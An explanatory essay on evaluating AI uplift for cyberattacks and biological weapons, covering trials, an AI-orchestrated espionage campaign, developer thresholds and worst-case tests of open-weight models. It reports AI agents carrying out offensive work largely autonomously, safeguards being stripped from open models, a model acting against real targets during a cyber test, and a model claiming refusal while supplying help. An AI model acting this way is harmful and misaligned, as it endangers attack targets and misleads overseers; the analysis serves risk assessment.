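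Anthropic's system cards show that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of those Anthropic reported.

Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks its skill at them probably came from general progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same trend more widely. Evaluators should therefore expect almost any better programming model to score higher on cyber tests, including one that mostly helps people write and repair software.

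### Trials with people

Few controlled trials have measured cyber uplift. The largest recent one is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The participants varied in skill, but all were less skilled than expert attackers.

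In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that AI mostly made no significant difference to how many people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

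An 18-point gain could matter a great deal, but the trial was too small to measure it well. If half the participants were novices, and AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest attack from 20% to 38%, the trial would have had only about a 43% chance of finding a significant difference. As in the biology trials, the lack of a significant result doesn't show that AI gave no uplift.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, which differs from making them better at every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but neither speedup was significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, the figures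 could understate the time it saved.

Safeguards also interfered. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups, so a model without safeguards might have helped more.

RAND soon had reason to doubt that these results still applied. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. People in the trial had up to eight hours, and almost all failed the harder challenges even with a chatbot.

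The result is strong evidence of uplift on these particular tasks, even though this was not a second uplift trial. No novices took part, there was no control group, and at least one run was easier than it should have been because the model used progress that a different model had made on the same target. But if an agent can do the whole job, the user's lack of skill matters much less than it does in a laboratory, where somebody still has to do the physical work. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent could now solve these challenges. They add that tests like theirs leave out active defenders and any help AI gives to defenders.

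IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a different pattern of who benefits. It describes a three-day Hack The Box contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Among those 120, experienced teams gained a lot, but less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The contest and the RAND trial also used different tasks and definitions of skill, so they don't settle whether novices or experts gain more.

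### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attacks provide evidence that is unavailable from a simulated network. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

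Anthropic said AI had done 80–90% of the campaign, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. It also said Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

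Outside security researchers disputed how much this showed. Kevin Beaumont complained that the methods were already familiar and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from models that often frustrated everyone else. Familiar methods don't count against uplift, since a model can help by making them less work to carry out. The missing indicators are a stronger objection, because without them outsiders had little way to check the account.

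Even if the 80–90% figure is right, it measures the model's share of the work, not uplift. If the model did 80% of the work as well as a person could, a team would need a fifth of the labour per campaign and could run five campaigns in place of one. At 90% it could run ten, but if checking the model's mistakes took a tenth of the original labour, it could run only five. The figure could also be too high because Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so the total would omit any work the group did elsewhere.

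Anthropic also didn't know what the group would have achieved without AI. A state-sponsored group might already have had skilled hackers and automated tools. If it did, the model may have added less than its share of the work suggests. The low success rate doesn't resolve this, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have tried or breached without AI.

### Speed, scale and depth

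In September 2026, Anthropic took a more useful approach, focusing on what difference the model made rather than how much it did. It defined cyber uplift as the harm people cause with AI beyond what they would cause without it, and looked for changes in the speed, scale and depth of attacks.

Its cases include a group of data thieves who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another member of the same network breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. A lone political hacker pursued 42 targets, got inside at least 14, and used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search service for exposing people's personal information.

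Anthropic observed that the attacks were familiar but their economics had changed, because AI could do work that once required a team. It also warned against using autonomy to measure harm. A person had directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, and a highly autonomous attack might achieve nothing, so a figure like 80–90% autonomy is a poor guide to how much damage a campaign did.

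The report is easier to check than the 2025 disclosure because it includes indicators of compromise for several operations. In July, Microsoft had also described methods that a suspected Russian espionage group used in one of these operations. This evidence helps confirm that the attacks took place, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

Anthropic still relied on its own judgement for that. It wrote that these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but it had no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. The data thieves appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large thefts, so some of their success may have had little to do with Claude. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, as it did in biology, so these cases can't show how much the typical attacker gains.

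The cases only partly support Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Two operators in one espionage group were undergraduates, but they were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. Their case is better evidence of uplift for people with some training than for novices.

None of these attackers used Anthropic's Mythos models, whose test results caused most of the alarm. The report therefore shows what people did with weaker models and may understate what they could do with the strongest. Its findings may also have been affected by the Mythos safeguards, which Anthropic says greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

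### Was Mythos Preview really better at finding flaws?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined Anthropic's two claims separately.

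The evidence on exploits favoured Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

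The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and about 3.6 times in May. A better model would produce such a rise, but so would spending far more on the search with a model that was no better. The organisations had both a new model and new credits, so the rise doesn't favour either explanation.

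AISLE, a security startup, tried to test whether smaller models could do the same work. It reported that even some small, downloadable models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could recognise them. But recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program, and a model that reports flaws everywhere will sometimes be right.

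Suppose a program has 10,000 places to check, 10 of which contain real flaws. Two models find the same nine flaws, but one also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless places and the other flags 0.1%. The first model produces about 509 reports and the second about 19, so a person using the first has almost 27 times as many reports to check.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from this kind of accuracy and from judging which flaws mattered most. The model was good enough at building exploits to test whether a suspected flaw was real. Cloudflare, one of the companies that used it, also reported few false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

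The sceptics' best example was curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But those tools, some of which used AI, had already searched the code. If they had left almost nothing to find, even a much better model would have found almost nothing. The result is good evidence that earlier tools worked well on curl, but weak evidence about how Mythos Preview compares with them on software that has been checked less thoroughly.

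A fair test would give several models the same code and budget, include flaws that could not have been in their training data, and count false alarms. Irregular's later comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came closer because both models attempted the same challenges. Astra found several previously unknown flaws that its predecessor missed, and its successful runs would have cost substantially less at equal token prices. The comparison can't settle the argument about Mythos Preview, but it is better evidence than a rise in recorded flaws that newer models are improving at finding them.

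### Do more recorded flaws mean more attacks?

Epoch AI counted the flaws the organisations recorded, not the ones attackers went on to exploit. Suppose the number of flaws recorded worldwide doubled from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1% of them in both years. The number exploited would also double, from 500 to 1,000.

Even though the share held steady, the number of exploited flaws would also have doubled, from 500 to 1,000. If attackers had exploited only as many flaws as before, the share would have halved to 0.5%. Exploitation would seem to have kept pace with discovery in this example, although better detection of attacks could produce the same pattern.

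Even so, attackers would not necessarily have gained more than defenders. A recorded flaw is usually one that somebody has reported, and defenders might have fixed many of the other 99,000 before anyone could use them. Without AI, attackers might have found some of those first. Some of the extra exploited flaws might even reflect progress by defenders, if they had discovered attacks that had been going unnoticed. But attackers can learn where to look from published flaws, and the count leaves out flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

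The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million computers. To judge who benefits, evaluators would need to know how many organisations attackers breached, how much damage they did, and whether defenders fixed flaws before attackers used them. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview were widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

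Defenders may get a head start if developers give them the strongest models first. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Developers can't withdraw a downloadable model, and users can often remove its safeguards. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made a larger jump.

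## What do developers decide when they cannot rule out uplift?

Developers usually add safeguards and release the model anyway. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry report that found several leading developers had recently done this because they could not rule out their models helping novices develop chemical or biological weapons. A developer can reasonably add a safeguard even if it thinks its model is probably harmless, because the decision also depends on how much harm the safeguard might prevent and what downsides it has.

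### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A simple rule is that a precaution is worthwhile when:

probability of the danger × harm avoided > cost of the precaution

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model gives novices material uplift. A filter would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if the model does, and nothing otherwise. The filter costs $30 million, including the value of the time that legitimate scientists lose when it blocks them. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million, so the developer should install it.

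There is still a 98% chance that the model is harmless. An outsider can infer from the filter only that the developer thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.6%, the point at which the filter's expected benefit equals its cost ($30 million ÷ $5 billion).

The rule is much less helpful when both the probability and the harm are guesses. If the probability is between 0.2% and 5%, and the harm avoided is between $500 million and $20 billion, the expected benefit is between $1 million and $1 billion. People can then justify the position they already hold on the filter by assuming a worse attack or a lower probability.

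Real estimates span about as wide a range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's August 2026 report guessed at the risk from a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic gave each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of trying to make one and each attempt a 1–10% chance of success. It put the chance that somebody would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per attacker per decade. With ten attackers, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the totals Mowshowitz reports.

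Mowshowitz thinks even the top of that range is too low. A state that expected to succeed would be more likely to try, and the chance of success depends on how much AI helps.

The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. If a new weapon did ten times as much damage, the expected loss would be about $690 million a year at the bottom and $276 billion at the top. A precaution that reduced the expected loss by a tenth would therefore be worth between about $69 million and $28 billion a year. That range is too wide to show whether a restriction that cost medical research $1 billion a year would be justified.

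### What do the frameworks ask for?

Developers don't publish a calculation like this for every model and rely on their capability thresholds instead. Anthropic calls its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives their wording as of June. The table summarises these alongside OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

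| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to new weapons |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
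| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

None of these wordings specifies how sure the developer has to be. For known weapons, Anthropic now presumes that a strong model has reached the CB-1 threshold. It wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For new weapons, it instead presumes that a model is below CB-2 until the evidence persuades it that the model can replace rare specialists.

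OpenAI relies on automated tests and expert assessments. Its framework requires safeguards before the release of a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the real one so that it has time to respond. If a model reaches the real threshold, then before releasing it the company must make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

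In February 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold covered any model able to "significantly help" an expert-backed team make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By June, it covered only models that could substitute for scarce experts. In the same June document, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which comes close to meeting the February wording.

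The old wording was flawed because it could cover any good research tool. But Mowshowitz worries that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help. Mowshowitz also no longer expects developers to take their thresholds literally, and instead expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model has crossed one if it seems dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks the release decisions so far have mostly been good. Even so, outsiders can't predict a company's decisions from thresholds that it may rewrite.

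### The decisions of 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include automated filters on chemical and biological topics and stronger security against theft of the model. The planning trial shows why the company was unsure. Anthropic reports an average score of 63%, plus or minus 13 points, with Opus 4, which was 2.53 times the control group's score. The company's threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8, well below the fivefold uplift it associated with significant additional risk.

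If the 13 points are a margin of error, the true ratio could have been between about 2 and 3, so the trial couldn't show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, which gives a ratio between about 1.2 and 2.1. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

Anthropic later placed AI and biological risk among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. Its reasoning fits the rule, because a severe enough harm can justify a filter even if it is unlikely. The February report still described significant uncertainty about how dangerous Opus 4 was.

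In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software by itself, and treated it as having reached the High level in biology. The company called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) had reported in June that OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach the High level in biology and was increasing its safety testing. Fortune called this the highest tier, but Critical is above it.

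### Why did Claude Fable 5 launch with most biology blocked?

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons, but it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The evidence for CB-2 included the crop-protection exercise, in which teams without a specialist did well, and a test on harmless viruses that scientists use in gene therapy. In that test, models predicted whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still assemble. Some older models did worse when the testers supplied misleading training data, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. The evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely had ideas that experts considered original, and that it carried out plans after noticing flaws in them.

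Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, which it listed as a limitation. The lack of testing should not change the estimate of danger, because an untested design may work. gentic.news argues that measurement gaps like this bias verdicts towards "not crossed".

Despite its verdict, Anthropic acted much as it might have if the model had crossed the threshold. It gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with extra filters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model at launch. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

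In February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the research that might contribute to a new weapon. It feared slowing beneficial science, and was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would do more good than harm. By June, blocking biology was no less harmful to science, but the company's estimate of the danger had risen.

In August Anthropic replaced the filter with a more precise one, which cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85%. The new filter restricted users less, but Anthropic had not decided that Fable 5 was safer. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

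Anthropic reached a similar verdict on the later Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is High but not Critical in biology. Its system card describes several exploratory tests, including one, which Turner quotes, where the model has to invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI uses this test because it believes scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. OpenAI's simulated laboratory test still has no threshold, so its result can't by itself trigger or lift a safeguard.

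Evaluators got a clearer answer much sooner in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level. It defines a model as Critical if it can build working attacks on many hardened systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. Within 25 days, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra to ruling it in. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with significantly stronger protections. In biology, more than a year after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to say "with full confidence" whether a model had passed CB-1. This must be partly because nobody can safely check whether a biological weapon works.

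### Which verdict did Anthropic change in August?

Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models together and take safeguards into account. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, changed the February conclusion on known chemical and biological weapons.

| Risk | February | August | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible | Filters had not covered contractors |
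| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change of label, despite stronger models |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | Precaution after an incident in testing |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, explains that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological filters did not run on the platforms where outside workers talk to Anthropic's models and rate them. This first change was unrelated to what the models could do. Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, who numbered about 50,000. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught.

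Anthropic then had the old conversations searched by Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 of them. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62.

Anthropic was right to change the rating anyway. If one person in 100,000 were malicious, as in the earlier invented example, a group of 50,000 would have a 61% chance of containing nobody malicious. Finding no misuse is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. The February verdict had relied on the filters, which prevent no harm where they aren't running. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic mainly worried that there could be similar gaps it had not found.

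Anthropic rated the risk for new weapons as low in both February and June, but its argument changed. In February, it called the risk low because its models could not give experts much help. By June, it thought Mythos 5 probably could, and called the risk "low, but higher than for any previous model". The "low" rating is broad enough that the risk could grow several times over without changing it.

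Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after AISI reported that Mythos 5 had acted against real targets during a cyber test, even though the company thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising an estimate of the danger to be careful can count the same worry twice, because the developer may also take precautions on the grounds that the possible harm is so large. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating for a better reason, which is that the arguments for "very low" might be wrong.

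### Should developers act before they have proof?

The best reason to act early is that good safeguards take months to develop, as METR points out. Fable 5's more precise filter, for example, arrived 59 days after the model. Suppose a decisive trial takes a year and a filter takes four months to build. A developer that waits for the trial before starting on the filter leaves the model unprotected for 16 months, by which time most users will have moved on to a newer one. Acting early is also easier to reverse, because a developer can remove a filter in a day but can't take back help already given to an attacker.

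Most industries learn from small accidents before a large one. Anthropic argues that biological attacks may come without such early warnings, so developers can't rely on correcting mistakes as they go. Brent and McKelvey's warning about a false sense of security is a good argument against treating a weak test as proof of safety, though it doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous.

gentic.news proposes intermediate warning levels that would require some caution on weaker evidence. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work a little like this. Such levels would make it easier to start a precaution, but they wouldn't tell a developer when to stop.

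The main objection to precautionary decisions is that they can lead developers to skip the test most likely to show that their strongest models don't need extra protections. After Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for every model with similar or greater general ability, and it reserved its expensive planning trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. This saved money, but it meant that Anthropic never ran the trial that had been inconclusive for Opus 4 on Opus 4.6.

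Anthropic still runs automated tests on these models, but a reassuring result seems to change little. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 that an earlier model scored. Anthropic did not regard this as a real decline, explaining that the model wrote shorter answers and skipped steps that the graders rewarded. On a DNA-screening test, the model succeeded for 2 of 10 targets, when even the "low concern" level required all 10. Anthropic's explanation of the virology score is plausible, and other evidence gave more reason for concern. But if a score of 0.85 would have increased Anthropic's concern, a score of 0.77 should have reduced it at least slightly.

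A developer that assumes a capability as a precaution can also come to believe the model has it, without ever deciding to. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In the summary for Mythos 5.1, it wrote "we judge that the model has" them. New evidence may explain the firmer wording, or people may have got used to the assumption. Anthropic can still reach a more reassuring verdict, as it did for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, whose uplift it considered limited, though with some uncertainty.

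Developers could avoid much of this problem by stating in advance what result would lead them to remove a safeguard. In the invented example, the developer would remove its filter if the probability of uplift fell from 2% to below 0.6%. For the probability to fall that far, the result would have to be at least 3.4 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one.

Active Site's laboratory trial tested the models of mid-2025. Its result was about seven times as likely under no uplift as under a tripling of beginners' success, but only 2.6 times as likely as under a doubling. A developer that feared a tripling could have removed the filter, while one that feared a doubling should have kept it and paid for a larger trial.

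## How can a worst-case reading inflate or deflate a finding?

A worst-case reading inflates a finding when people forget that the dangerous explanation was only an assumption. It can also deflate later findings, because people who have heard several false alarms may dismiss a well-founded one. Evaluators can make the opposite mistake by treating a test that was likely to miss uplift as proof that there was none.

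### Worst-case tests and worst-case readings

In a worst-case reading, an evaluator takes an ordinary result, such as a high score on a biology test, and assumes the most dangerous explanation that fits. This adds no evidence, whereas a worst-case test does. In that kind of test, testers put in as much effort as they think a determined attacker could, to measure how much such an attacker might get out of the model.

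OpenAI ran a worst-case test in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, so tests of the release version alone would have missed what an altered version could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an internal version that the company had made as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Wallace said the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do.

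OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. The altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, about the same on SecureBio's biology tests, and no better on any cyber test. In biology, it usually matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of existing open models but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's safety advisers judged even the altered version below High in both fields.

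Any test result is a lower bound on a model's capability, even if it is called an "upper bound", because somebody else might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum. Trying harder to draw out the capability still makes a low score more convincing, because a dangerous model is then less likely to get one.

The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look slightly too dangerous, because OpenAI did not modify those models to bring out their full abilities. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The rating of o3 therefore seemed to depend heavily on the fourth. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for High in advance but did not share them.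 OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thought it had at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

A release can also look harmless because it adds little to what people already have. If each of ten releases added three points to the best open model's score, the score would rise by 30 points, though no single release had seemed important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

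Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other developer of a leading open-weight model that had reported such a test before release, though their survey of models dates from October 2025. Open models have improved a great deal since. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

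Z.ai has since become more cautious. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In November it helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls worst-case tests a necessary step before an open release and says that ordinary tests give only a lower bound. There is still no agreed way to run worst-case tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

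### How pessimistic assumptions add up

Cautious evaluators often choose the more dangerous value when they are unsure. Each choice may be defensible, but the errors multiply. If an evaluator triples each of five estimates to be safe and then multiplies them together, the result will be 243 times too high.

The same thing happens with assumptions. Suppose an alarming scenario requires five things to be true, such as the model's untested advice being correct and the user being able to follow it. Each has a 10% chance, so the evaluator can't rule out any of them. But if they are independent, all five will be true only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If one being true makes the others more likely, the answer changes enormously:

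| How the assumptions are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 |
| The first has a 10% chance, and each later one has a 50% chance if those before it hold | 1 in 160 |
| They always hold together | 1 in 10 |

Real assumptions usually fall between the first row and the last, as the steps of an attack do. An evaluator who treats the assumptions as independent can therefore make a real danger look negligible, while one who accepts all five makes the danger look certain. Listing the assumptions makes it easier to see which one to test first.

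People can also inflate a finding as they repeat it. An evaluator can truthfully say they "cannot rule out" uplift whether they think the chance is 2% or 60%. Readers can't tell which is meant, and a headline writer may say that the model "can" give uplift. Some newspapers did something similar with Anthropic's biological cases, when they described research that "could support" weapons development as weapons development. Developers could make this kind of exaggeration harder by publishing a rough probability alongside "cannot rule out".

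Proxy tasks cause a similar problem when people treat a score on the safe task as a measure of ability to do the dangerous one. Even an accurate score shows only how well the model does the proxy task, and the score may also be too high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that test questions resembling a model's training data can inflate its apparent ability. Faults in the test can also inflate it. METR reports that an early version of one of OpenAI's biology tests overestimated performance, and that OpenAI then fixed it and retested all the models.

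### The 2023 study of open-weight models

A missing control group can make a model look dangerous when its users would have done as well without it. For example, researchers at MIT and SecureBio asked 17 people to pretend to be terrorists and spend one to three hours finding out how to obtain a dangerous virus (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. All of them could search the web and question two versions of an open-weight model from Meta, one with its safeguards and one without, so no group used the web alone.

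The version with safeguards nearly always refused openly malicious requests, and the other version nearly always tried to help. The researchers checked the conversations against a private list of the information a person would need. Nobody obtained enough of it, though one participant came very close. The model also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. But their exercise compared a model with safeguards to one without them and had no group with only the internet, so it showed what the safeguards blocked, not what the model added to a search engine. The researchers wrote that online sources and scientific papers already contained enough information to map out several routes, so an internet-only group might have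 found much of that information.

The researchers anticipated this objection. They replied that models make information quicker and easier to understand, and that they were not claiming models provide information people can't get elsewhere. That is plausible, but they needed an internet-only group to measure the difference. One of them later agreed publicly that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk, but still defended the warning about future models.

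The warning's prediction has held up fairly well for written work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models did far better than novices with only the internet. That comparison supports the prediction, but it doesn't make the 2023 study, which lacked one, better evidence.

Repeated citation can also make a weak study seem stronger than it is. *Propaganda or Science*, a critique of a policy paper on open models, traced all the paper's references on biological risk. The best evidence it found was statements from Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest ultimately depended on a single experiment without a control group. An experiment should count as one piece of evidence, no matter how many papers cite it.

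A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* agreed with the criticism that a control group is vital, but thought the study was enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers did better tests. These views are consistent because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely.

### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

The simplest way to understate the danger is to read a null result as proof of safety. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear uplift, for example, but it would probably have missed a doubling. RAND's 2024 planning exercise had a similar weakness, and its main result also did not show an important difference between users. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that partway through, RAND added a group with a lot of experience of language models, whose average score was almost double that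 of the corresponding teams. This group could have done well by chance or because of other skills, but its score suggests that the ordinary teams may not have got all the help the models could give.

The lack of any catastrophe so far is another kind of null result, and it is weak evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight models, goes slightly too far in arguing that we should not treat it as such evidence. An attack by now would be more likely if open models made attacks easy, so the absence of one is some evidence that they don't. The evidence is weak because few people attempt such attacks, preparation can take years, and the most capable open models are only months old.

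Refusals can hide what a model knows. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-answer biology questions because it refused them. An altered version that no longer refused beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The alteration had also added some ability, but the original's zero does not show that it knew nothing about the subject.

Evaluators can correct for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers, but this can overstate the model's ability if the refused questions were harder. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 32%, and its corrected score is 80%. If it would have got only 24 of the refused questions right, its true score would be 56%.

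When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it also published corrected scores for older models. Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions on a human pathogen test, so its corrected score was based only on the small share it answered. GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks on a protein design test that SecureBio struggled to draw conclusions from the rest. On one of those tasks, GPT-5.5 said in every attempt that it could not help but then often supplied much of what the task required, so scoring every refusal as zero would have left out that help.

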